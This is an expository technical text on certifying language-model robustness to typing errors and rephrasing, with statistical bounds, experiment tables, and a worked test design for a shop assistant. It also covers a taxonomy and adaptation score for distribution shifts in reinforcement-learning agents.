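A failure probability is easier to bound for uniform noise in a box than for real typing errors, which may depend on each other and on the text. The bound transfers from the uniform distribution u to the true distribution D under two assumptions. Within the box, D gives no region more than K times the probability that u gives it, and D puts at most ε_B of its probability outside the box. For any failure event F,

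P_D(F) ≤ K·P_u(F) + ε_B.

The first term bounds the failures inside the box, and the second bounds those outside. Suppose K = 3 and ε_B = 0.01. A failure rate of 2% under uniform noise then guarantees a failure rate of at most 7% under the true noise. To guarantee at most φ = 10% under the true noise, the rate under uniform noise must be at most (0.10 − 0.01)/3 = 3%.

The assumption about K is hard to justify for text. A distribution over a finite list of edits gives some single points positive probability, while the uniform distribution gives every point zero probability, so no finite K works for all events. The inequality may still hold for the failure event that matters, but that needs a separate check.

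Zhou and colleagues certify a single prompt by comparing its margin (the distance to the decision boundary) with a threshold. Their main theorem is very conservative. If noise in the box shifts the margin by between −1 and 1, with a mean of 0, the numbers above give a threshold of √(2·ln(3/0.09)) ≈ 2.65, even though any margin above 1 rules out every failure inside the box. At φ = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the theorem always requires a margin larger than the largest possible shift in the box. They also use Chebyshev's inequality, which certified more prompts.

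The experiments used three open models on classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 random changes per example. Certification used Chebyshev's inequality, and the table shows averages over tasks. A certified prompt should keep its correct answer under at least 90% of the changes, which is probabilistic robustness with ρ = 0.1.

| Model and type of change | Accuracy lost to the changes | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean accuracy | Certified before and after correction |
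|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% | 7.9%, 17.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% | 8.9%, 36.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% | 9.4%, 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% | 20.7%, 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% | 8.8%, 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% | 32.4%, 63.8% |

The losses are higher than for typical tasks because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which the changes reduced accuracy by more than 1%. Llama's low recovery under format changes is due to one task on which the correction made accuracy much worse. On the other five tasks, Llama recovered 58% of the loss on average. Altered versions of certified prompts were almost always classified correctly.

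Zhou and colleagues also derive a guarantee for new prompts. If s of m sample prompts are certified, accuracy on new, randomly altered prompts is, with confidence 1 − ψ, at least

(1 − φ)·(s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))).

With 70 prompts, 60% of them certified, and 95% confidence, the bound is 39%. A direct test would usually give a better bound. If the model answered 90% of the same 70 prompts correctly after one random change to each, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 74%.

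Most of this evidence concerns answers that are determined by the first generated token. In a preliminary test on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changes to the text lowered Qwen's accuracy by 34.3 percentage points. Correcting an early layer recovered 63% to 69% of this drop, but correcting a late layer made the drop larger.

### Making a claim about rephrasing testable

Suppose an online shop says that its assistant for questions about returns "is robust to rephrasing". With the missing parts filled in, as in Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the claim could be that for at least 90% of customer questions, at least 95% of rewordings get an acceptable answer.

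- **Target:** whether the answer agrees with a reference answer written by the shop's staff. A consistently wrong assistant therefore fails.
- **Perturbation distribution:** the rewordings R(·|x) that customers write when asked to put question x in their own words. The assistant answers each one once, with the settings used in the shop.
- **Quantifier:** all but a fraction ρ = 0.05 of the rewordings and runs.
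- **Tolerance:** at most 10% of questions may miss this standard.

Let q(x) be the probability that the answer to a random rewording of x is unacceptable. The claim is then

P[q(x) > 0.05] ≤ 0.10.

To test it, the shop draws 400 questions at random from its records and collects 59 independent rewordings of each. A question passes if all 59 answers are acceptable. The earlier sampling bound implies that a question with q above 0.05 passes with probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049.

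Suppose 12 questions (3%) fail the test. By the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the failure rate over all questions is at most 0.03 + 0.061 = 0.091, with 95% confidence. At least 95.1% of questions with q above 0.05 fail the test, so such questions make up at most 0.091/0.951 = 0.096 of all questions. This supports the claim, but 14 failures would not have.

The test takes 23,600 answers and is strict. An assistant that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong on every question would fail about 5.7% of questions, which is too many. Allowing a few errors per question would make the test fairer but would require more rewordings.

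Small measurement errors can also determine the result. In Kelly and colleagues' audit, about 0.3% of all answers were possibly correct but marked wrong. At that rate, a perfect assistant would fail on 16% of questions, so people should recheck every rejected answer. They should also check samples of accepted answers, because if the judge accepts half of the bad answers, the same test supports only q ≤ 0.10. If 1% of rewordings change a question's meaning and the assistant answers them as worded, 45% of questions would wrongly fail. People should therefore check all the rewordings before the test, not just the ones that cause failures.

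A claim that allows failure on up to 5% of rewordings doesn't cover a user who looks for a wording that fails. Requiring success on a fixed list, as reliable@k does, is easy to check but covers only that list.

### Shifts for reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions and learns from the resulting rewards. Its actions affect which inputs it sees next, so its data can change even when its environment doesn't. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates what changes, when it changes and what is observed.

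To define what changes, they split one step of interaction into five parts. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and gives a reward r:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s)·p(o|s)·p(a|s, o)·p(s′|s, a)·p(r|s, a, s′).

A shift is a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors. A shift in p(s) is a change in the starting state, because later states result from earlier steps. A shift in p(a|s, o) is a change in how the policy runs, such as lower numerical precision, and doesn't include ordinary learning.

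An observation shift changes what the agent observes without changing the underlying state, as when a faulty thermometer gives a wrong reading. A starting-state shift changes the state in which the agent begins, as when the room has become warmer. A reward shift changes what counts as success.

The change may occur between training and deployment, during continued learning, or both. An observed effect, such as lower success or different visited states, may not reveal its cause. Suppose a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, although both the starting probabilities and the camera have changed.

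Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) to reach a target on a grid. After 250 episodes, they changed one mechanism and let learning continue for 150 more. The table gives the average shift adaptation score over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changes | Change on the grid | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
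| Observation | View shifts by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Rounding of the numbers that determine the action | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transitions | Obstacles start to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | Moving costs more, and reaching the target earns less | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN has the highest score of the three for moving obstacles, but PPO has the highest for a shifted view, so a test of only one change could have favoured either of them. The score is

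√(Z_final·Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)·(1 − G)·(1 − Z_end)].

Z_end is the success rate at the end, T is the recovery time, H is the length of the period after the shift, and G is the gain from the lowest success rate to the final one. Z_final is the average success rate after the shift, adjusted towards the average before it.

For DQN with moving obstacles, average success fell from 0.958 to 0.804. The lowest value was 0.660 and the final value was 0.912, so G is 0.252. With Z_final = 0.844 and T = 91 episodes, the numerator is 0.877 and the denominator is 1.040, giving a ratio of 0.84. For PPO, Z_final was 0.568 and Z_end was 0.404, and the same calculation gives 0.37. The table's values differ slightly because they average the scores of separate runs.

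The adjustment in Z_final can reward a larger loss of performance. If two agents both average 0.5 after the shift, but one averaged 1.0 before it and the other 0.5, their Z_final values are 0.67 and 0.50. With the other terms equal, the agent that lost half of its performance gets the higher score. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate change in success separately, but their success rate is an average over 50 episodes. One failed episode can lower it by at most 0.02, so even a complete failure right after the shift would barely change it.
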